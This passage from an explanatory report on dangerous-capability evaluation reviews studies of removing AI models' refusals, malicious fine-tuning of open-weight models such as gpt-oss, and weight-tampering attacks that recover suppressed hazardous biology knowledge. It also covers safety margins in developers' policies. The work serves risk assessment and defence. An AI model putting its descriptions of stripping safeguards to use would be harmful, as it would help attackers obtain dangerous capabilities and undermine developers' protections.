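The effort put into elicitation should match the attacker's sophistication. A test aimed at unskilled users may need only modest elicitation. For sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to combine prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and to keep revising them until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and more work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, evaluators stop only when no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. Independent reviewers then read the records.

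Stopping when gains level off is sensible, but its reliability depends on what the evaluators know. A team that spent months rewording prompts for the original CyberSecEval 2 set-up might have stopped when its scores levelled off at a low value, but the large improvement came from redesigning the software. A plateau shows that one approach has stopped producing gains, and the evaluator still has to argue that an attacker would not try another.

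Goemans and colleagues list several such weaknesses. Some people have reasons to keep better methods secret. A state may hold a private collection of software flaws, which would give it better training examples than the evaluators have. Fine-tuning may also not carry over to new tasks, and commercial pressure may tempt developers to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Their main remedy for the first two weaknesses is to set the threshold conservatively, so that a model that does somewhat better in the real world than in the test would still not be seriously dangerous.

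According to the essay from Redwood Research, a developer can substitute its own red team for the attackers it worries about, as long as the team is at least as capable. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try and would each be more skilled. If such a team cannot reach a dangerous score, the terrorists probably cannot either. This holds for what the essay calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same.

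The comparison is persuasive for amateurs but much less so for states. Barnett and Thiergart note that a state's abilities are largely secret, so evaluators cannot easily tell whether they have matched those abilities. They add that a state may have little reason to use the model, because it can often do the harm more easily without it. That would change if the model exceeded human experts or made large-scale attacks much cheaper.

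Developers have started to write the relative standard into their policies, though not always in enough detail to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 75% for how well it justified its elicitation effort. The framework said that the effort should reflect the attackers' resources in each scenario, and it listed fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups among its methods. It did not specify the attackers' assumed resources or the amount of compute used for fine-tuning. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell from a failed test which attackers would also fail to elicit the capability.

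Treating every failed test as inconclusive would also cause problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that strong protection for a model can restrict beneficial uses and slow development, and that developers run dangerous-capability tests to find out when it is necessary. If no result could ever show that such protection was unnecessary, the tests could not serve this purpose. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends partly on how bad a missed capability would be and on whether the developer could correct the mistake.

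### The conditions applied to open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone fine-tune it or work with a version that does not refuse, which only the developer could do before release. Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as evaluators. The developer may still have more compute, better data and closer knowledge of how it trained the model, but it had limited time to use them before release, and outsiders can keep working on the weights for years.

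A red team may be more skilled than any likely terrorist, but if a model's weights are public, it also has to be more skilled than whoever produces the modified version that the terrorist downloads. Redwood Research accepts that a red team is not more capable than the whole open-source community, and doubts that a developer could find any substitute for the entire machine learning research community. This matters less for a closed model, because the red team can read the community's published methods and apply them in the next round of tests.

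The argument works for a closed model over time because the developer can repeat the tests. The developer treats conditions as fixed for a few months, tests the model, and tests it again when scaffolding or training methods improve. If the score rises too far, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can retest just as often, and a higher score would be a useful warning to people who defend computer systems or screen orders for biological materials, but the developer cannot take back copies it has already released. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may therefore need more foresight, and that monitoring may not catch harm from modified versions in time.

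Open weights do not weaken other parts of the inability argument. How well capture-the-flag exercises substitute for real attacks does not depend on who holds the model, and neither do the measurements of unaided human performance.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore make a bounded claim, but that claim becomes less informative over time. Evidence gathered in October 2026 might support the claim that a team with $50,000 and the methods published by then could not raise the model above a certain score, but it would be weak evidence of what the same team could do in October 2028. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes the same point about GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. Although GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, its developers would struggle to rule out every later improvement in scaffolding, so they would need to rely on how far the model is from being dangerous.

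Because of this uncertainty, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds and describe how they elicited them, so that others know which methods remain untried. When the developer will have no control over a model after release, as with open weights, it calls for elicitation testing beforehand. The most demanding such test is to train the model for the dangerous skill, as an attacker would, and measure how capable it becomes.

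## Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Worst-case fine-tuning means training a model before release to be as capable as possible in a hazardous domain, in order to estimate what an adversary could do with its weights. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning and used it in 2025 before publishing its two open-weight gpt-oss reasoning models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, write that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which an adversary can modify before using.

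An adversary can train the model to stop refusing and to perform better at the dangerous task. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions about hazardous biology and answers four of the other ten correctly, for a score of 4%. If it would be equally accurate on the questions it refused, a version that never refuses would score 40% without having learned any more biology. Further training in biology might raise the score to 55%. A developer who tests only the shipped model would then underestimate the score an adversary could reach by 51 percentage points, and one who removes the refusals but does no further training would underestimate it by 15.

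Measuring the two increases separately is useful because they require different resources. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already publicly available, as Wallace and colleagues note, so a developer should assume that even unskilled users will have the 40% version. Reaching 55% requires suitable training data, chips and someone who can run the training.

### Models without their refusals

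Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what happens when someone removes the refusals and does nothing else. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model, they estimated

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of 1,111 separate, openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the shipped model and the same model without safeguards. A model with 80% accuracy that complies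 with 5% of dangerous requests has an effective dangerous capability of 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If it complies with 95% after someone removes its safeguards, that rises to 0.76, and the safety gap is 0.72.

In biology, the Llama models' accuracy increased with size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the shipped models to as much as 95%. The safeguards had suppressed the models' answers without removing much of their knowledge.

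Among the shipped models, larger ones knew more but also refused more reliably, so effective dangerous capability stayed roughly level as size increased and was below 0.05 for most models. Without safeguards, it grew with size. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. A developer who tested only shipped models could have wrongly concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was no more hazardous than one with 1 billion.

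The measure is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge gets about 25% on four-option questions by guessing, so if it complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on harmless questions may overstate how well a model would answer dangerous ones. They used harmless questions because no public benchmark pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

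Removing safeguards can damage a model in ways that multiple-choice tests don't detect. One of the two techniques in the toolkit lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the other had little effect on quality. An evaluator who used only the more damaging technique might underestimate the capabilities a more careful adversary would get from the model.

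### Publishing results with and without safeguards

Much the same team had already argued that developers should publish both sets of results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what each combination would imply:

| Result without safeguards | Shipped model reliably refuses | Shipped model often complies |
|---|---|---|
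| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to host or to publish as open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to host with restrictions, but not to publish | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

One study applied this approach to four closed models, using chemistry questions from WMDP. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. If a developer treated 60% accuracy as too dangerous, o1 might be suitable for restricted hosting, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards first. If the limit were 80%, both could be released, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a reason for concern about its successor. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on only 39 dangerous requests.

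Few companies had published enough to fill in such a table when Bowen and colleagues reviewed them in early 2025. OpenAI had reported both results for o1. Anthropic had reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models but not on the shipped version, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the shipped model. Meta had publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside evaluators mostly tested shipped models, perhaps because they had no access to the others.

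Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate matters even if the model cannot do serious harm without safeguards, because the rate shows whether the developer's safeguards will be good enough when a later model does become dangerous. This answers the objection that a developer needs only one convincing safety argument. Companies that host their models therefore have good reason to publish both the refusal rate and the result without safeguards. For open-weight models, the result without safeguards matters far more, since users can remove the refusals.

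Even that result may be too low, because a model without refusals has had no extra training in the hazardous skill. The favourable top-left cell of the table therefore supports an open release only if such training would add little. Bowen and colleagues accept that tests give only lower bounds on risk and recommend safety margins. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss and did this extra training.

### The adversary in OpenAI's study

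OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two models, with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of the larger model to study whether an adversary could fine-tune it to reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would add much to what existing open models already offered. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

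The assumed adversary has technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the researchers trained gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, using the same RL system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raises the larger model's score on AIME 2024 without tools from 56.3% to 95.8%.

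A seven-figure budget is large for a model of this size. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at 2026 rental prices of $2.00 to $3.99 an hour. An adversary near the top of the seven-figure range could rent as much computing time as the original run used, though the developer also had to pay for data, staff and earlier experiments. Very few of the actors described in the section on cost could match this adversary's money or skill.

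The researchers did not apply worst-case fine-tuning to AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. They judged that gpt-oss was far from High capability in that category and that a little more training would not bring it to that level.

### Biology

Wallace and colleagues first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and performed about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then used RL to train it on biology tasks, including public and internal questions, with access to a web browser throughout. Early experiments had shown that models were furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they also had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into existing protocols for gpt-oss to find.

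Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. The four main tests gave these results:

| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
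| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The shipped model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so that score doesn't measure its knowledge. On the second test, the one-point lead over o3 is too small to matter, and OpenAI puts o3 ahead in the model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also ran four tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that also had a browser.

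The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by working around its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but its lead was often small. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, and its differences from all three on the long written answers were within the noise. It was clearly ahead only on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was also ahead without the extra training.

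The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High in biology depends heavily on the two protocol tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI had found that o3 exceeded expert scores on three of four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Both protocol tests are fairly small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, and experts and models both answered 52 from TroubleshootingBench, so the margins of error for scores near the expert level are about 9 and 13 percentage points. But both tests are closer to laboratory work than tests of recall are.

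### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line, standard security tools and a browser. They blocked websites containing solutions, then tested the model on professional-level challenges kept out of the training set and on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a sequence of steps.

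The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI. These are pass@12 scores, which already count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the cyber ranges unless the researchers gave it hints. Four of the five ranges were in the easy category. These scores are evidence that the models could not run such operations unaided at the time, but they are a poor measure of what the training added, because a model that used to fail at the second step of an attack and now fails at the ninth would still score zero.

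Wallace and colleagues explain that biology improved more than cybersecurity because most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing hardly helped with them. The fine-tuned model did not try the browser 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with knowledge of security.

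The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four points. To estimate the effect of further repetition, they fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If α is 1, this is the usual formula for independent attempts. If α is below 1, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes and so add less. With α at 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones.

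From this curve, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That estimate could be far from the true number, because it depends on the shape of the curve they chose. Making that many attempts would be practical mainly against a target that the attacker can reset, such as a private copy of open-source code.

### Less biology in the pretraining text

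OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of the reduced biology data by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut like this. They used the same method to train both models to stop refusing requests.

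gpt-oss did no worse in biology than its general ability would predict, as it should have if the cut had worked well. The researchers concluded that halving the data had little effect, and suggested that an adversary might not gain much by adding biology data back through further pretraining.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. A model may learn a fact well from half as many documents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of removing every document that contains it. The two models also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small effect. The researchers list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's scores further than RL did.

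### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods before release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, with another partly addressed. The changes included adding the training data on faulty protocols and correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance.

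METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers read descriptions of the data and records of the model's behaviour, but did not repeat the fine-tuning because, as OpenAI later explained, it required so many resources. Their review is evidence that the method was reasonable, but not an independent replication.

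METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds for High capability in biology or the reasons for them, though OpenAI told METR it had set them in advance. An outsider can see that gpt-oss scored below experts on certain tests, but not how much higher it would have had to score to change OpenAI's decision.

The study also left out actors with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

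### How much was left to surface

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after the extra training. The study is the most thorough public assessment of what a skilled adversary could do with a particular set of open weights. It is weaker evidence about latent capability in general, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL, so Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in its general abilities.

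In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 10% on a hazard test. The developer's own post-training raises the score to 45%, and worst-case fine-tuning then raises it to 48%. Looking only at the last three points could understate the effect of RL, which may also account for most of the 35 points gained in the developer's post-training. The small final gain would mean that the developer had already brought out most of the skill before worst-case fine-tuning began. The 48% score would still be the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the finished model.

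Weak fine-tuning may also explain the small gain in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have brought out the model's full capabilities. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with many cryptography challenges but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software they used around the model was also basic, and other researchers had obtained better results by dividing work among several agents.

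The researchers could have helped to separate these explanations by running the same fine-tuning on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the main RL run. If the score had risen from 10% to nearly 45%, that would have shown that the method could bring out a latent skill. If the method had failed to recover this known skill, that would have suggested it was too weak to support a reassuring conclusion about the final model.

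The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so those models could probably do better than they scored. gpt-oss was therefore probably a smaller advance over them than the scores suggest, which strengthens OpenAI's case that its release added little. But the study does not show how dangerous an adversary could make Kimi K2. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had error bars several points wide. Practical qualities such as ease of fine-tuning and the tendency to invent facts could also matter to an attacker.

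### Which checkpoint to test

A developer that publishes only a finished reasoning model should start worst-case fine-tuning from that model, as OpenAI did. Outsiders will have those weights and can build on the RL the developer has already done. If the developer also publishes the base model, it should test both, because an adversary can use whichever works better.

Starting from the finished model will usually be easier than starting from the base model, but it may not always lead to a higher score. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models often solved fewer problems than their base models when both had hundreds of attempts. An adversary with a large budget might therefore do better on some tasks by training the base model only for those tasks, a possibility Wallace and colleagues did not test.

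If a developer publishes only a base model, the results for its finished model are a useful guide to what outsiders could get the base model to do, but not an upper limit. Outsiders may fall short of those results because they lack the developer's training data, or exceed them on a hazardous skill that the developer had no reason to train. The base model is also harder to test directly. For example, the Safety Gap Toolkit works with models that follow a chat format, and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may need changes before evaluators can use it on base models.

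A company that keeps its weights private also has to consider theft. A thief might take an earlier checkpoint that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing every checkpoint would be impractical, but the company can test the most capable ones and delete or better protect the rest.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Evaluators can also modify a model's weights to learn about attacks that use only prompts. Engineers test a bridge under heavier loads than they expect it to carry, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made or obtained 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which developers had tried to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that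 tampered with the model's weights or internal activations.

The table gives results for the original model and three of the suppressed ones. Random guessing on the biology questions would score about 25%.

| Model or suppression method | Biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
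| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Prompting raised the second model's score by only two points, so an evaluator who used only prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score by 40 points. The last model resisted both prompting and tampering, but it could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance was of little use.

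The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. Some milder forms of tampering recovered less knowledge but helped predict which models the prompt attacks would succeed on.

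Worst-case fine-tuning could help the developer of a closed model. If fine-tuning cannot recover a dangerous skill, a customer who can only write prompts is unlikely to recover it either, even with a prompt that nobody has invented yet. This argument does not apply to open-weight models, because an adversary can fine-tune them too.

The 65 models are also not very varied, since they all descend from one model with 8 billion parameters and most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. As in the password experiments, the researchers knew in advance that there was something to recover. An experiment with nine models trained to refuse gave similar results for fine-tuning, but nine models were too few to establish how well tampering predicts the success of prompt attacks.

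Later researchers have tried to make such tests easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks and defences in one framework and measures both harmful compliance and general ability after each attack. Its standard tests mainly cover safeguards, so a developer would still need to add the specialist training and hazard tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

### Why o3 no longer works as a yardstick

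The comparison with o3 made OpenAI's results easier to interpret. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a fine-tuned model weaker than o3 was probably below High as well. In August 2025, however, o3 was not OpenAI's most hazardous model in biology, because the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High.

As of October 2026, o3 is no longer close to the frontier. OpenAI has since placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and o3 dates from April 2025, so the strongest open models of 2026 have probably passed it. If a new model scores below o3 even after worst-case fine-tuning, that is still reassuring about how dangerous it could become, but a score above o3 does not show whether the model has reached High. To find out, its developer would need to compare the result with the High threshold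 itself, and OpenAI has not published the scores that mark that threshold.

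## Safety margins for capabilities that surface later

A safety margin is how far below a dangerous test score a model must be before its developer releases it. Developers need to choose a margin even when they know which score marks a dangerous level of skill. If that score is 60%, a model that scores 59% passes without a margin, but a slightly different set of questions could have raised its score to 60% or higher.

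### What the margin has to cover

A safety margin has to allow for measurement error, under-elicitation during testing, and methods invented afterwards. Suppose the safety threshold is 60% and a model scores 35% on a test of 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Suppose also that the best methods available today, which the testers did not use, would add 8 points. On pessimistic assumptions, the model could then reach 52%, still below the threshold. If new methods add another 15 points over the next year, it could reach 67%.

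A longer test would not solve the problem. With 400 questions, the margin of error falls to about 5 points, but the pessimistic total is still 63%. Measurement error can make a score too high or too low, but the other two allowances can only raise the estimate, because an attacker who gets worse results with a new method can go back to the old one. Worst-case fine-tuning before release shrinks the allowance for under-elicitation, but no test can measure the effect of a method that does not exist yet.

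*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and triggering protective measures before a model reaches the level of concern. One way to do this is to make the test easier to pass. The paper cites Anthropic's 2023 rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so the rule partly accounted for repeated attempts.

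A safety margin only works if scores rise as models approach the danger level. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints, so we can't tell from those scores how far any model was from success.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Percentage points are an awkward unit for a margin, because ten points on a hard mathematics test may represent much more progress than ten points on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

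1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers relied on results in earlier papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. One of these papers describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, so the gain was about 1.

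| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | From 1 to more than 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | Same |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 or more on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
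| Imitating a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Same |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, more than 67 in harder mathematics | 10% | Same |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These figures leave out human labour, which could be substantial. Training one of the checking models required 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

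Higher running costs are a bigger obstacle for a company with millions of users than for an attacker who needs one answer. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, generating 100 answers and checking them to pick the best costs about $2.

To use these factors as a margin, a developer has to express the danger level in the same unit. Suppose the developer estimates that a model would become dangerous at 8 times its present effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The model would pass with a fivefold margin, because an enhancement equivalent to 5 times its present effective compute would leave it below the danger level, but it would fail with a twentyfold margin. Both margins are consistent with the survey, so the result depends on which one the developer chooses.

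The survey is now mainly historical evidence. Its examples date from GPT-3 and the first versions of GPT-4, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their finished models. A developer that multiplied the effective compute of a 2026 reasoning model by 9 to allow for step-by-step reasoning would count that improvement twice.

### Steep curves, flat curves and combined gains

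Estimating C′ requires a curve relating training compute to performance, and researchers often have only two points on it. In one case, 200 times as much compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%, while a better checker raised it by 8 points. Davidson and colleagues assumed that equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of points. Under that assumption, the better checker improved the score as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

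For the cleaned scientific text in the table, the same assumption gives a gain of 1,700 on the MATH benchmark, or 1.2 million if the model also answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. If bigger models hardly do better on a test, even a modest improvement from another source appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. A large gain may therefore reflect how little scale helps on that test more than how powerful the enhancement is.

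Other problems tend to inflate the figures. The estimates for step-by-step reasoning come from a large model that had too little training for its size, and newer models gained less. Researchers who introduce a technique may also choose benchmarks on which it performs best.

A safety margin has to account for how the dangerous skill itself improves, and it may not improve smoothly. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, better performance on each step raised the success rate on the whole task from 0.6% to 60%. A developer that measured only success on the whole task might think the model was far from the dangerous level until shortly before it got there. Some enhancements also let a model do things that no amount of pretraining would allow, such as running code. The compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for these enhancements.

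The effect of combining enhancements is also hard to predict, because their gains may not be independent. If they were, developers could multiply them. Two enhancements that each gave a factor of 5 would give a factor of 25 together, far above the danger level of 8 in the example. If the second added only a factor of 1.5 once the first was in place, the total would be 7.5, just below the danger level.

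Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish and that combined gains usually fall well short of the product of the individual gains, but they found too few studies to test this. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, shows that gains can shrink or remain large when techniques are combined. Six techniques together nearly doubled the score of its one-billion-parameter version, from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain equivalent to using a little over 6 times as much compute. Adding the last of the six did not raise the score. With all six in place, generating a million candidate programs per problem instead of a thousand still produced a further gain equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 100.

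### How much is left after good post-training

In 2024, METR measured how much it could improve a model that its developer had already trained well. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. First it ran successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same simple scaffolding. Then it used only the June 2023 version and improved the scaffolding, adding tools for browsing and editing files. The most advanced agent proposed eight actions at each step and took the one that a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest.

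| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffolding | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffolding | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best scaffolding | 38% ± 6 |

METR calculated that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when it switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a model that has already been trained competently for this kind of work is hard to improve dramatically.

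A gain that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter for a safety margin. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points. The agents attempted the same tasks, so the real range may be narrower, but a cautious developer would plan for the upper end.

The 26 points may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. The 8 points may be an underestimate, partly because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised fine-tuning but no RL. METR's tasks also allowed only one submission each, whereas repeated attempts produced nearly all the improvement Wei and colleagues found in their hacking agent. OpenAI had also probably done more to improve GPT-4 at ordinary tasks than at dangerous ones, which may leave more room for improvement on the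 dangerous ones.

The size of the safety margin should depend on which version of the model the developer tested. For a base model or an early post-training checkpoint, the margin should be about as large as the difference between two generations of models. The margin for known methods can be smaller if the developer tested the finished model. OpenAI's gpt-oss study supports this, at least in cybersecurity, where none of the extra methods the researchers tried added more than four points.

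Neither study provides much evidence about new methods. METR ran its tests before developers released reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL. A margin based on METR's 8 points would have covered better scaffolding for GPT-4 but might not have covered that kind of training.

### Forecasting later gains

To set a margin for future methods, a developer needs to know how fast such methods improve. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to extend the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. They call their estimates very rough and mainly conclude that current data are insufficient. They recommend running experiments on how enhancements combine and testing dangerous skills directly instead of relying on averages across ordinary tasks.

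Past gains may also be a poor guide to future ones, because some kinds of improvement can happen only once. Davidson and colleagues give the example of generating many answers and submitting the most common one, which may leave little room for refinement. They expect more from better tools, better agent designs and training data that models generate themselves. They also note that larger models often benefit more from an enhancement than smaller ones.

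Studies from 2025 and 2026 add individual measurements but do not establish a rate. The gains described above range from at most four points in the gpt-oss cybersecurity tests to more than 23 for the hacking agent that Wei and colleagues improved. These results cannot be read as a trend because the starting models, tasks, budgets and scoring rules all differ. But they show that a margin suited to one method and domain may be several times too small for another.

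### From a sixfold buffer to case-by-case judgement

Anthropic (2023) tried to put a number on its safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It classed a model as needing stronger protection if the model was already dangerous or could become so with post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost, so the definition covered some capabilities that had not yet surfaced.

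For a model that cost $200 million to train, 1% of the training cost is $2 million, more than most attackers could spend. The same 1% limit would provide a much smaller safety margin for a cheaper model. At 2026 rental prices, 1% of the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b is only $42,000 to $84,000, far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an adversary. Some enhancements in the 2023 survey also cost more than 1% of the training cost, including the one that imitated a stronger model.

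Anthropic's early policy also specified a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold and required tests at least every three months. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the interval between tests.

| Version of the policy | Required distance from the threshold | When Anthropic reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Sixfold buffer | Every three months |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | "Sufficiently far", with no number | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods |
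| 3.4 (July 2026) | No number | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |

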